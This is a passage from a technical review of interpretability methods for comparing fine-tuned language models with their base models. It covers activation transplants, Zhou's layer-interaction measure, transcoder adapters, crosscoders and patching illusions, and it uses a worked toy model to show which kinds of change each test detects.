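| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, low-rank adapters | 82% | 73% | 89% |
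| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored close to zero, so the overlap is not due to chance. But the share of accuracy kept is measured from zero, which makes a high share easy to reach. If we measure from Llama-7B's accuracy of 66% instead, the original 72 heads close 7 of the 16 points between Llama-7B and Goat-7B, or 44% of the gap. For FLoat-7B, they close 38%. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

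### Moving head outputs into the base model

Cross-model activation patching then showed which step had improved:

1. Run the fine-tuned model and the base model on the same prompt.
2. Save the outputs of one group of heads in the fine-tuned model.
3. Run the base model again, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones, and let its remaining components compute as usual.
4. Measure the base model's accuracy, and repeat for each group.

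Inserting the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B made it as accurate as the donor. Doing the same with the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also raised its accuracy substantially. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism.

The transplant is good evidence that the two models encode this information compatibly, because the base model could use the donor's signals without translation. It is weaker evidence that the donor computed those signals the way the base model does. The value fetchers perform the last step, so their outputs already contain the name of the object. The transplant would have succeeded even if the donor had found the object by a new method, as long as it encoded the answer in the base model's format.

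The result for the position signal is more informative, since the base model still had to turn a position into an object. But the transplanted heads came from the 175-head circuits, so some may have no role in the base model's own circuit. The main evidence for an inherited mechanism is that the models share heads whose functions did not change. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the base model's circuit and added about 100 heads to it.

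### Crossing earlier and later layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates the contribution of the donor's earlier layers from that of its later ones. He divides both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of earlier and later layers. Each run measures a margin, the score of a token $t^+$ that the fine-tuned model prefers minus the score of a token $t^-$ that the base model prefers:

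$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

$U$ is the activation produced by one model's earlier layers, and $L$ is one model's block of later layers. To choose the tokens, Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt and stops at the first position where their top predictions differ. He then measures the effect of swapping in the fine-tuned later layers, once on the base model's activations and once on the fine-tuned model's own:

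$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{ft}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ft}} = Y(U_{\text{ft}}, L_{\text{ft}}) - Y(U_{\text{ft}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

The upstream-dependence interaction is $C = \Delta_{\text{ft}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. If it is near zero, the later layers are equally effective on either model's activations. If it is positive, they work better on the activations of the model they were trained in.

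For example, two hypothetical pairs of models could both have a margin of −2 in the base model and +3 in the fine-tuned model.

| Earlier layers | Later layers | Margin, pair A | Margin, pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −2 | −2 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | −1 | +2 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −1 | −1 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | +3 | +3 |

Restoring the base model's later layers to the fine-tuned model lowers the margin by 4 in both pairs. A researcher who ran only this test would conclude in both cases that the behaviour depends on the later layers. Moving the fine-tuned later layers into the base model gives different results for the two pairs. In pair A the margin rises by only 1 and the base model's token still scores higher, so $C = 4 - 1 = 3$. In pair B the margin rises by 4 and the new token scores higher, so $C = 4 - 4 = 0$.

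The interaction has no direction. Written out in full, it is

$$C = Y(U_{\text{ft}}, L_{\text{ft}}) - Y(U_{\text{ft}}, L_{\text{base}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{ft}}) + Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

and exchanging the roles of earlier and later layers leaves it the same. A positive value could equally mean that the earlier changes need the later ones. It shows that the two changes reinforce each other, and only the individual cells show whether either works alone.

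### Later layers that work on base activations

Zhou applied the test to seven models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, dividing each at layer 19 of 32. The clearest case of a portable change is OpenMath2, which was trained on mathematics. On math prompts, its later layers raised the margin by 3.43 on the base model's activations and by 3.28 on OpenMath2's own. The interaction was −0.15, with an interval that includes zero, so the gain evidently did not depend on changes to the earlier layers.

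Zhou describes this as a large, domain-specific capability located in the later layers. The margin doesn't fully support that description, because it measures only one token, at the first disagreement, and that token may reflect how the model words a solution rather than whether it can find one. When Zhou made two other fine-tuned models continue from either their own token or the base model's at such a point on GSM8K, their own token made the continuation only 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points more accurate. Showing that the mathematical ability moves with the layers would require letting the hybrid write complete solutions.

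For most of the other models, the two changes reinforced each other. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, the interaction was −0.54 for OpenMath2, +1.57 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version and +2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an open instruction-tuned model. It was +0.46 for an earlier Tulu checkpoint trained only on example answers. These values are not strictly comparable, because each model's predictions differ from the base model's at different positions and over different tokens.

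Further training doesn't always produce an interaction. Zhou continued training the base model on program code or biomedical text, which reduced its loss on held-out text of the same kind by almost 5%. On the common prompts, the interactions were −0.002 and +0.018. But on biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was +0.28, so a test on unrelated text can miss a dependence that appears on text like the training data.

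Zhou measured an interaction of +1.39 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which Ward and colleagues induced backtracking, so its earlier and later layers changed in ways that work together. This makes it more plausible that the base model failed to backtrack partly because its earlier layers lacked a necessary signal. But Zhou's measurement used ordinary disagreements over the next token, and backtracking could be an exception.

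Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from different families, the instruction-tuned later layers raised the margin by 0.76 on average when they received base activations and by 2.44 when they received activations from their own model. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top prediction in 22% of cases with base activations and in 51% with their own. A researcher who tested these layers only in the base model would usually see them fail to produce that token, although they often produce it in their own model.

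### The same answers learned in two ways

The released models differ in data, training method and amount of training, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. He fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B base models to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and the answer spelled backwards. One version of the training specified the format with an ordinary instruction, and the other used an invented code such as "::DAX::". Both versions had the same problems, target answers, number of updates and other settings, and every trained model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

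| Base model | Training run | Interaction, ordinary instruction | Interaction, invented code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.4 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.6 | +5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.8 | +2.9 |

The invented code raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.6 on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already puts the base model's activations in a useful state, while a model must learn to interpret a new code before its later layers can produce the right format.

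This resembles the distinction between a trigger and a readout. Both versions of the training teach the same output, but only the invented code requires a new trigger, and part of that trigger seems to form in the earlier layers. If so, a late-layer transplant into the base model can fail because the trigger is missing, even when the transplanted layers contain a complete readout. We could not tell from the failure alone which part was missing.

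The negative values on Llama need a different explanation, because there the fine-tuned later layers had a larger effect on base activations than on fine-tuned ones. One possibility is redundancy. Suppose the base model's margin is −2, the fine-tuned activations or the fine-tuned later layers alone raise it by 6, and both together raise it by 8. Then $\Delta_{\text{base}} = 6$, $\Delta_{\text{ft}} = 2$ and $C = -4$. Undoing either change in the fine-tuned model would leave a positive margin, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would judge both unnecessary.

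### Layers that changed and layers that mattered

Researchers often choose which layers to study by measuring how much each layer's activations or attention changed during fine-tuning. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that change most are also the ones the task depends on. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation.

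They measured change in three main ways: how far each head's attention pattern had moved from the base model's, how well the logit lens could read the correct answer from each layer, and how much the geometry of each layer's activations had shifted. They measured importance with edge attribution patching, which scores every connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big)\cdot \nabla_{a_v} M(x)\right]\right|$$

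Here $x'$ is the prompt with its key information masked, such as the word "tedious" in a film review. The difference $a_v(x) - a_v(x')$ is the change in $v$'s input when $u$ gets the masked prompt, and the gradient estimates how that change affects $M$, the model's margin for the correct answer. The 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90% of the models' performance in the settings tested.

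Geometry shifted most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, while the pattern of attention change varied with the model and task. Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than attention change was, and the layers whose attention changed most were often not the important ones. Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak.

The evidence that importance is concentrated in the 400 chosen connections is weaker than it looks. Replacing their signals with those from masked prompts reduced performance by 79% to 86%, but doing the same to 400 random connections reduced it by 44% to 67%. The chosen connections clearly matter more, but disturbing almost any set of that size would cause much of the damage.

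We would also expect this mismatch if fine-tuning reused old components. The researchers scored importance inside the fine-tuned model, so a head that identifies sentiment words will score high even if training never altered it. The geometric comparison has the opposite bias. It tends to show the largest differences in the last layers, regardless of where the weights changed, because the residual stream accumulates every earlier change. The masking also hides some of what training taught. If a model has learned to reply with a single label, it will do so for both intact and masked reviews, and the components responsible will show little difference.

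Li and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on inheritance. Fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a different kind of task, especially when the two tasks relied on many of the same components. When the researchers froze the shared components during training, the model kept some of the performance it would otherwise have lost. Fine-tuning had therefore changed components that the other task already used, rather than only adding new ones.

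### An adapter for the changed computation

A more direct way to measure how much a change matters is to undo it in the fine-tuned model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* for the feedforward layers, which process each token position separately. They replaced the feedforward layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with those of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

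The resulting hybrid kept the reasoning model's attention and embeddings but showed little sign of reasoning. Its answers were only slightly longer than the base model's, and its accuracy was moderately higher on some math benchmarks. The changed feedforward layers are therefore necessary for most of what distillation added. The experiment doesn't show that they are sufficient. Testing that would require putting them into the base model with its original attention, the remaining cell of a four-way comparison like Zhou's.

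The researchers then trained a sparse replacement for what they had removed. Beside each base feedforward layer they placed an adapter $T$ that approximates the change in that layer's output:

$$\text{FF}_{\text{ft}}(x) \approx \text{FF}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x), \qquad T(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)\, d_i + b$$

Each of the 8,192 features per layer has a vector $w_i$ that determines when it is active and a direction $d_i$ that it adds to the residual stream when it is. An adapter feature therefore computes something, reading one pattern and writing another, whereas an SAE describes an activation that already exists. The adapters were trained to match the reasoning model's activations and next-token predictions while keeping few features active.

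It also included a "bridging" loss, which passes activations from the adapted model through the original reasoning model's remaining layers and vice versa. When Hu and colleagues left this loss out, the activations still matched closely by a standard error measure, but exchanging layers between the two models changed the output much more, so a close match evidently doesn't guarantee that activations are interchangeable.

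With the complete training, the adapted model wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the reasoning model's accuracy gain over the base model. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39% of tokens. The figure was 28% for the hybrid and 9% for the densest adapter, which averaged about ten active features per layer.

This recovery can't be compared with the 8% that Venhoff and colleagues obtained on average for distilled models, because their hybrid could only steer the base model, while the adapters add a new computation at every layer and keep the reasoning model's attention. The adapters' success shows that a sparse set of changes is enough, but it doesn't show what proportion of the parts is new. The adapters were also trained on 380 million tokens of reasoning text, so they may have learned some features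 that the reasoning model doesn't use.

### What the adapter features do

Hu and colleagues had a language model sort 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% responded to mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% were directly related to reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. But they counted features without weighting them by their effect, and a feature that responds to a punctuation mark could still control what the model does next. They also point out that the activating text shows where a new computation occurs, but not whether the representation it reads is new.

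Their study of hesitation avoids the problem of counting. They picked out 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that are active mainly on the template tokens around the prompt, together 2.4% of all features. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved answer length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

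Since the first group consists of features that promote those words, the removal was almost certain to work. Adding the features to the hybrid is a better test. Without either group, the hybrid hardly ever wrote "wait". It wrote the word 0.2 times per thousand tokens with the template features, 1.5 times with the hesitation features, and 8.2 times with both. Zhou's formula gives an interaction of about 6.5, so transplanting either group alone would have badly underestimated that group's role.

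The researchers traced what activates the hesitation features and found few connections from other adapter features apart from the template ones. Most of the input came from the tokens through the base model's computation. Hu and colleagues take this as support for Ward and colleagues' finding that distillation repurposed existing representations. In the terms used here, the adapters would be a new readout attached to inherited signals. However, the reasoning model's changed attention also helps carry those signals, so the trace can't establish that they are entirely inherited.

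### Base activations that damage the recipient

A transplant can change behaviour simply because it harms the recipient. An example comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied models fine-tuned on documents that state false facts, and found that the average difference between the fine-tuned and base activations, even on unrelated text, reflected the subject of the training. To test whether this average difference $\bar\delta$ mattered, they restored the base model's value along that one direction and left the rest of the fine-tuned activation alone:

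$$x^{\text{ft}} \leftarrow x^{\text{ft}} - \big(u \cdot (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}})\big)\,u, \qquad u = \bar\delta / \lVert\bar\delta\rVert$$

This edit removes only what fine-tuning changed, whereas ablation would remove the whole signal, so the edit is better suited to comparing models. In all three models tested, the edit raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the models had been using the change. In Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama 3.2 model, it also reduced the loss on ordinary web text, as expected if the change was a form of overfitting.

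In Gemma 3 1B, the edit slightly raised the loss on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues had repeated the edit with 64 comparison directions, each the difference between two activations of the base model at random positions. These raised Gemma's loss about as much as the direction under study did, so the rise doesn't show that this direction had become useful for general text. In the other models, the comparison directions had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had shifted Gemma's activations so much that base activations were disruptive along almost any direction. On the fine-tuning documents, the direction under study still had a much larger effect than the comparison directions, so that part of the result holds for Gemma too.

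The comparison directions were built from real activations because a random vector may have little effect on later layers, which would make almost any other direction look important beside it.

### Dormant pathways

A successful transplant can also be misleading. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching a direction can produce the expected behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use.

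Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the network is processing $x = 1$ and an experimenter patches in the value from $x = 5$ along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, and their difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$:

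$$h = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is what it would be for $x = 5$, although the third unit still holds 1. The patch produced this output by using the variation in a unit that has no effect to switch on one that is normally silent, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the patched direction carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The model correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient, partly by tracking whether the name that appears twice, John, came first or second in the opening clause. The researchers searched one feedforward layer for a direction that would reverse this information when patched. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Yet patching the layer's entire activation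 didn't reduce the preference at all, which suggests that the layer doesn't normally carry the information. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 14%. By contrast, patching a direction found in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 128% after a similar removal.

These patches were between two prompts in one model, but patches between two models could mislead in the same way. If the toy network were a fine-tuned model and its base model computed the same hidden units, a patch along $v$ from the base model would also succeed. The experimenter would conclude that both models use this direction to carry the signal, although neither does.

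The risk of an illusion is greatest when researchers search for a direction that produces the desired output, because any direction that does so will satisfy the search, whatever the mechanism. Venhoff and colleagues trained their steering vectors this way. The backtracking direction of Ward and colleagues is at less risk because they computed it from average activations in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such illusions less likely.

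Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a reply in which Wu and colleagues question how often it occurs in practice. However, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the model's normal range, and constructs examples in which this activates hidden pathways while the output appears to confirm the hypothesis. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the toy network the distinction between the misleading direction and the real one depends on the choice of coordinates, and that after a suitable rotation the misleading direction would count as the real one. The distinction is firmer in a transformer, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

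### Controls for transplants

The easiest check is to transplant a model's activation back into the same model, which should leave the output unchanged. In Zhou's experiments, the output matched exactly. That rules out faults in the code, but the two models might still encode the same information along different axes. Zhou therefore fitted a rotation from one model's activations to the other's on half of the prompts and repeated the test on the rest. The average interaction was 1.61 without the rotation and 1.62 with it, so a simple rotation doesn't explain the results. Zhou also moved the boundary between earlier and later layers. The average interaction was positive at every boundary but fell from about 1.7 with the boundary at 40% of the model's depth to 0.3 when only the last layer counted as late, so a result from one boundary is a good guide to the interaction's sign but not to its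 size.

To check for damage to the recipient, researchers need comparison transplants of the same size along directions the recipient uses. If they suspect a dormant pathway, they can patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction, then remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore. If the effect remains after both changes, the direction is much more likely to carry the signal in normal use.

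Researchers can also check whether a transplanted activation is one the recipient would ever produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's ordinary activations and measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the software flags a patch when its distance $D$ is above 2. It treats a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in output, and as suspect otherwise. For normally distributed data, the average of $D^2$ equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary activation in a residual stream with 2,000 entries would have a $D$ of about 45. A limit of 2 would therefore flag everything unless the software rescales the distance. Setting the limit from held-out ordinary activations, such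 as at their 99th percentile, would avoid this.

For transplants between models, even a well-chosen limit on how unusual an activation can be may exclude the cases most likely to involve something new. If fine-tuning created a new signal, the base model never produces it, so any activation that carries it will be unusual for the base model. It is safer to keep unusual transplants and compare each with other activations that are equally unusual for the recipient but unrelated to the behaviour. If only the transplant from the fine-tuned model produces the behaviour, general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

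## Which kinds of change each test detects and misses

A transplant can fail because the donor's signal is new to the recipient, or because the donor encodes an old signal in a different place. The other tests are ambiguous in similar ways. A toy model that we can solve by hand makes the tests easy to compare. It is only an illustration, because it has no noise or nonlinear layers, and we know exactly what fine-tuning changed.

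### A model with two signals

The state of the toy model is a vector in four dimensions, with perpendicular axes $e_1$ to $e_4$ of length 1. The base model uses only the first two:

$$h = x_1 e_1 + x_2 e_2, \qquad y = w \cdot h, \qquad w = (1, 0)$$

The signals $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated, and each has mean 0 and mean square 1. The readout $w$ lists the weights on $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the other two weights are 0. The base model therefore outputs $y = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$.

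Each fine-tuned version faces idealised forms of four tests:

- For SAE transfer, the base dictionary has two latents, with directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, and each latent's value is the state's component along its direction. The score is the unexplained variance.
- The crosscoder has no sparsity penalty and as many latents as it needs, one for each separate signal.
- Steering adds one unit along a direction, and the score is the change in $y$.
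- A state transplant sends one model's state through the other model's readout.

### Five changes to the toy model

**Amplification.** Suppose fine-tuning triples the first signal, so that $h = 3x_1e_1 + x_2e_2$ and $y = 3x_1$. The base dictionary still reconstructs the state perfectly. The crosscoder's latent for $x_1$ has length 1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned one, so its relative norm is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, although fine-tuning added no new mechanism. Steering along $e_1$ has the same effect in both models, and putting the fine-tuned state into the base model makes it output $3x_1$ too. The formatting latents that grew during reinforcement learning on mathematics resemble this case.

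**A new readout.** In this case, fine-tuning leaves the state unchanged and changes $w$ to $(1, 2)$, so that $y = x_1 + 2x_2$. The reconstruction error is zero and both relative norms are 0.5, because these measures depend only on the state. Steering along $e_2$ raises the fine-tuned model's output by 2 and leaves the base model's output unchanged. Ward and colleagues found this pattern for backtracking in Llama.

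**A new trigger.** Suppose $x_2$ is active on poems in the base model and on program code in the fine-tuned one. The base dictionary contains $e_2$, so its error is zero on both kinds of text. But the two models share each crosscoder latent's activation, so the crosscoder needs two latents along $e_2$, one for poems with a relative norm of 0 and one for code with a relative norm of 1. With the readout still at $(1, 0)$, the output doesn't change, so neither steering nor transplants detect the change. If the trigger of $e_1$ had changed instead, transplanting the fine-tuned state would carry the new behaviour into the base model. The refusal direction that Galichin and colleagues built from base latents in Gemma 2 2B looks like this second kind of change.

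**A new direction.** Suppose fine-tuning adds a weak signal $x_3$ with a mean square of 0.01, unrelated to the other two, and gives it a weight of 10 in the readout:

$$h = x_1e_1 + x_2e_2 + x_3e_3, \qquad y = x_1 + 10x_3$$

The base dictionary misses $e_3$ completely, but the unexplained variance is only

$$\frac{0.01}{1 + 1 + 0.01} \approx 0.5\%$$

This half a percent accounts for half the variance of the output, because $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$. If we replace the fine-tuned state with its reconstruction, the output returns to $x_1$ and the new behaviour disappears. Something similar may explain why the reconstruction error of Minder and colleagues' crosscoder contained so much of the difference between base and chat Gemma.

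**A moved representation.** Suppose fine-tuning moves both signals to the unused axes and adjusts the readout to match, so that $h = x_1e_3 + x_2e_4$ and $y = x_1e_3 \cdot e_3 = x_1$. Behaviour is identical on every input, but the base dictionary misses 100% of the variance, and each model's state produces an output of 0 in the other. By these tests, the whole representation is new. The crosscoder gives a different result because it can represent each signal with one latent that has a base direction and a fine-tuned direction of equal length. The relative norms are then 0.5, and only the right angle between the two directions reveals the move. A move like this may partly explain the failed SAE transfer on Gemma v1, but it can't be the full explanation, because the error there was about 16 times the variance, whereas a move in the toy model leaves an error equal to the variance.

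| Change | Fine-tuned output | Variance missed | Relative norm of affected latents | Steering effect (base, fine-tuned) | Fine-tuned state in base model | Base state in fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ amplified | $3x_1$ | 0% | 0.75 | along $e_1$: 1, 1 | $3x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| New readout of $e_2$ | $x_1 + 2x_2$ | 0% | 0.5 | along $e_2$: 0, 2 | $x_1$ | $x_1 + 2x_2$ |
| New trigger for $e_2$ | $x_1$ | 0% | 0 and 1 | along $e_2$: 0, 0 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
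| New $e_3$ | $x_1 + 10x_3$ | 0.5% | 1 | along $e_3$: 0, 10 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Representation moved | $x_1$ | 100% | 0.5, at a right angle | along $e_3$: 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

SAE transfer and the relative norm disagree in two rows, in opposite ways. After the change of trigger, SAE transfer detects nothing new, but the relative norm classifies a crosscoder latent as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. After the move, the SAE dictionary fails entirely, but the relative norm classifies the crosscoder latents as shared.

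After the new readout, the new direction or the move, steering has some effect in the fine-tuned model and none in the base model. Knowing which model the steering direction came from helps to tell these changes apart. A direction taken from the base model works in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model only after the change of readout. After the move, the base model's $e_1$ no longer affects the fine-tuned model's output, and the new direction, $e_3$, can't be taken from a base model that has no such signal.

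Zhou's interaction, which combines all four pairings of state and readout, is zero for the first three changes. It is $10x_3$ for the new direction and $2x_1$ for the move, so the interaction can be large without any new behaviour. Rotating the moved state back before each transplant, as in Zhou's control, would reduce the move's interaction to zero. No rotation could remove the interaction for the new direction, because the base state contains no information about $x_3$.

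### Direction, trigger and strength

The trigger row assumes that two latents with the same direction can be different parts of a mechanism, which readers may doubt. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in image models. The study paired latents from SAEs that differed only in random seed, removed each latent separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

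As a check, Li copied the SAEs and kept each latent's decoder direction but shuffled the encoder weights among the latents, so that each direction became active on different parts of the images. None of the 640 pairs of original and shuffled latents passed, although the two decoder directions in each pair were identical. Among ordinary pairs from different seeds, 12% to 70% passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

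Li also gives a formula for how far the contributions of two latents differ at the layer where the SAE operates, as a share of the first latent's squared contribution:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the latents' directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across the data, and $r$ is the strength of the second latent relative to the first. They correspond to direction, trigger and strength, respectively. Li used the formula for two dictionaries of one model, but it applies equally to the two versions of a signal in the toy model, with the fine-tuned version as the first latent.

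| Change | $c$ | $\rho$ | $r$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ amplified | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| New readout of $e_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New trigger for $e_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New $e_3$ | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Representation moved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The trigger change and the move have the same total error for different reasons, so the three quantities are more informative separately. A crosscoder fixes $\rho$ at 1 for every latent, so its relative norm measures strength and the angle between its two decoder directions measures direction. The readout doesn't appear in the formula.

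### What reconstruction error treats as dispensable

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, compares two ways to price a direction that a dictionary leaves out. Squared reconstruction error charges its mean square $m$. The alternative is to fit linear readouts to the activations, fit them again to the reconstructions, and charge for the difference in their predictions. Averaged over all possible targets, the two costs are

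$$\text{reconstruction cost} = m, \qquad \text{readout cost} = \left(\frac{m}{m + \lambda}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the fitted weights small. The readout cost levels off near 1 once a signal is strong enough to predict from, and further strength hardly matters.

In the toy model with $\lambda = 0.001$, leaving out $e_3$ has a readout cost of about 0.83, compared with almost 1 for $e_1$ or $e_2$. The same omission adds only 1% as much reconstruction error as leaving out $e_1$. The low error in the new-direction row is therefore due to the metric, and a researcher who fitted a probe for $x_3$ to the reconstruction would see that the signal was missing.

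Changing the metric doesn't by itself keep the weak direction in the dictionary. Reconstruction error and readout cost both rise with $m$, so a dictionary with room for two directions would drop $e_3$ under either metric. Deshpande proves this for reconstructions with a limited number of dimensions and no sparsity. Giving some targets more weight than others can change which direction is dropped. In the toy model, targets that depend on $x_3$ would need only about 21% more weight than those that depend on $x_2$ for keeping $e_3$ to give the lower readout cost. With reconstruction error, they would need 100 times as much weight. To choose such weights in model diffing, however, researchers would have to know in advance which behaviours fine-tuning had changed.

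The relative norm of 1 for $e_3$ likewise assumes that the crosscoder has a latent to spare for such a weak signal.

### Rotated dictionaries

The toy model's dictionary happens to have latents that line up with the signals. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show why reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. They analyse a linear dictionary whose directions are the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix $W$. Let $Q$ be any rotation, and replace $W$ with $W' = WQ$. The reconstruction multiplies the activation by $W'W'^\top$, and

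$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so it is exactly the same as before. The latents' values change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$, which can alter every one of them.

Rotating the toy model's dictionary by 45 degrees gives latents with the values $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt2$. They reconstruct the base state perfectly, but neither corresponds to a signal that the model uses separately. If fine-tuning triples $x_1$, a crosscoder with these latents has fine-tuned directions $(3, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-3, 1)/\sqrt2$, each of length $\sqrt5$. Both relative norms are $\sqrt5/(1+\sqrt5) \approx 0.69$. The original dictionary showed one signal amplified and one unchanged, whereas the rotated one shows two amplified latents. Both reconstruct perfectly, so we can't use the reconstruction score to choose between them.

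Sparsity removes some of this freedom. When only $x_1$ is active, the original dictionary needs one latent and the rotated one needs two, one of them negative, which an SAE doesn't allow. Gupte and colleagues therefore use the linear case only as a simplified stand-in for an SAE. But sparsity may not determine the latents uniquely when many concepts share a few dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Twenty lay in a single plane, and the other 80 were unrestricted. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the 80. Latents for the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, though the SAEs still recovered the plane. The researchers caution that unstable latents in real models may not all have this cause.

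### Stale dictionaries

If a representation has moved, the frozen dictionary should reconstruct it poorly, but a dictionary of the same size adapted to the new state should reconstruct it well. Gupte and colleagues call the difference between the two errors a staleness penalty. With two latents in the toy model, the move gives the frozen dictionary a squared error of 2 and the adapted one an error of 0. For the new $e_3$, both have an error of 0.01, because the adapted dictionary still minimizes its error by keeping $e_1$ and $e_2$.

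The researchers trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on text written by the previous generation, and trained control models for the same amount on human-written text. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the original models fitted each new generation worse than its control. In Gemma, the fit worsened slightly in an early layer and greatly in a late one. Training the SAEs further removed most of the difference in reconstruction error.

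In Pythia, however, the repaired SAEs were less useful than the originals. Simple classifiers limited to the best one, two or five latents still did worse than in the control models, but classifiers that used all the latents did about as well. The information was still there but spread over more latents, as expected from a rotation. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind. The training also damaged the models. By the fifth generation, Pythia predicted real text much worse than its control did, so the shift was probably harsher than in ordinary fine-tuning.

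Even a successful repair doesn't show that the concepts are the same. If fine-tuning had deleted $x_2$ from the toy model and put an equally strong, unrelated signal along $e_4$, two adapted latents would still give an error of 0.

### Refitted and frozen readouts

After the move in the toy model, a probe trained on the fine-tuned state would recover $x_1$ perfectly, while the base model's own readout would return 0. Deshpande proves a general version of this. Refitted linear readouts, with a given penalty on their weights, make the same predictions from two sets of activations for every possible target exactly when

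$$XX^\top = \hat X \hat X^\top$$

where each row of $X$ and $\hat X$ is the activation on one example. If the two sets have the same number of dimensions, this means that one is a rotation of the other, possibly with a reflection. A refitted probe therefore can't detect a move, but the frozen layers of a network, whose weights expect the old axes, may fail completely.

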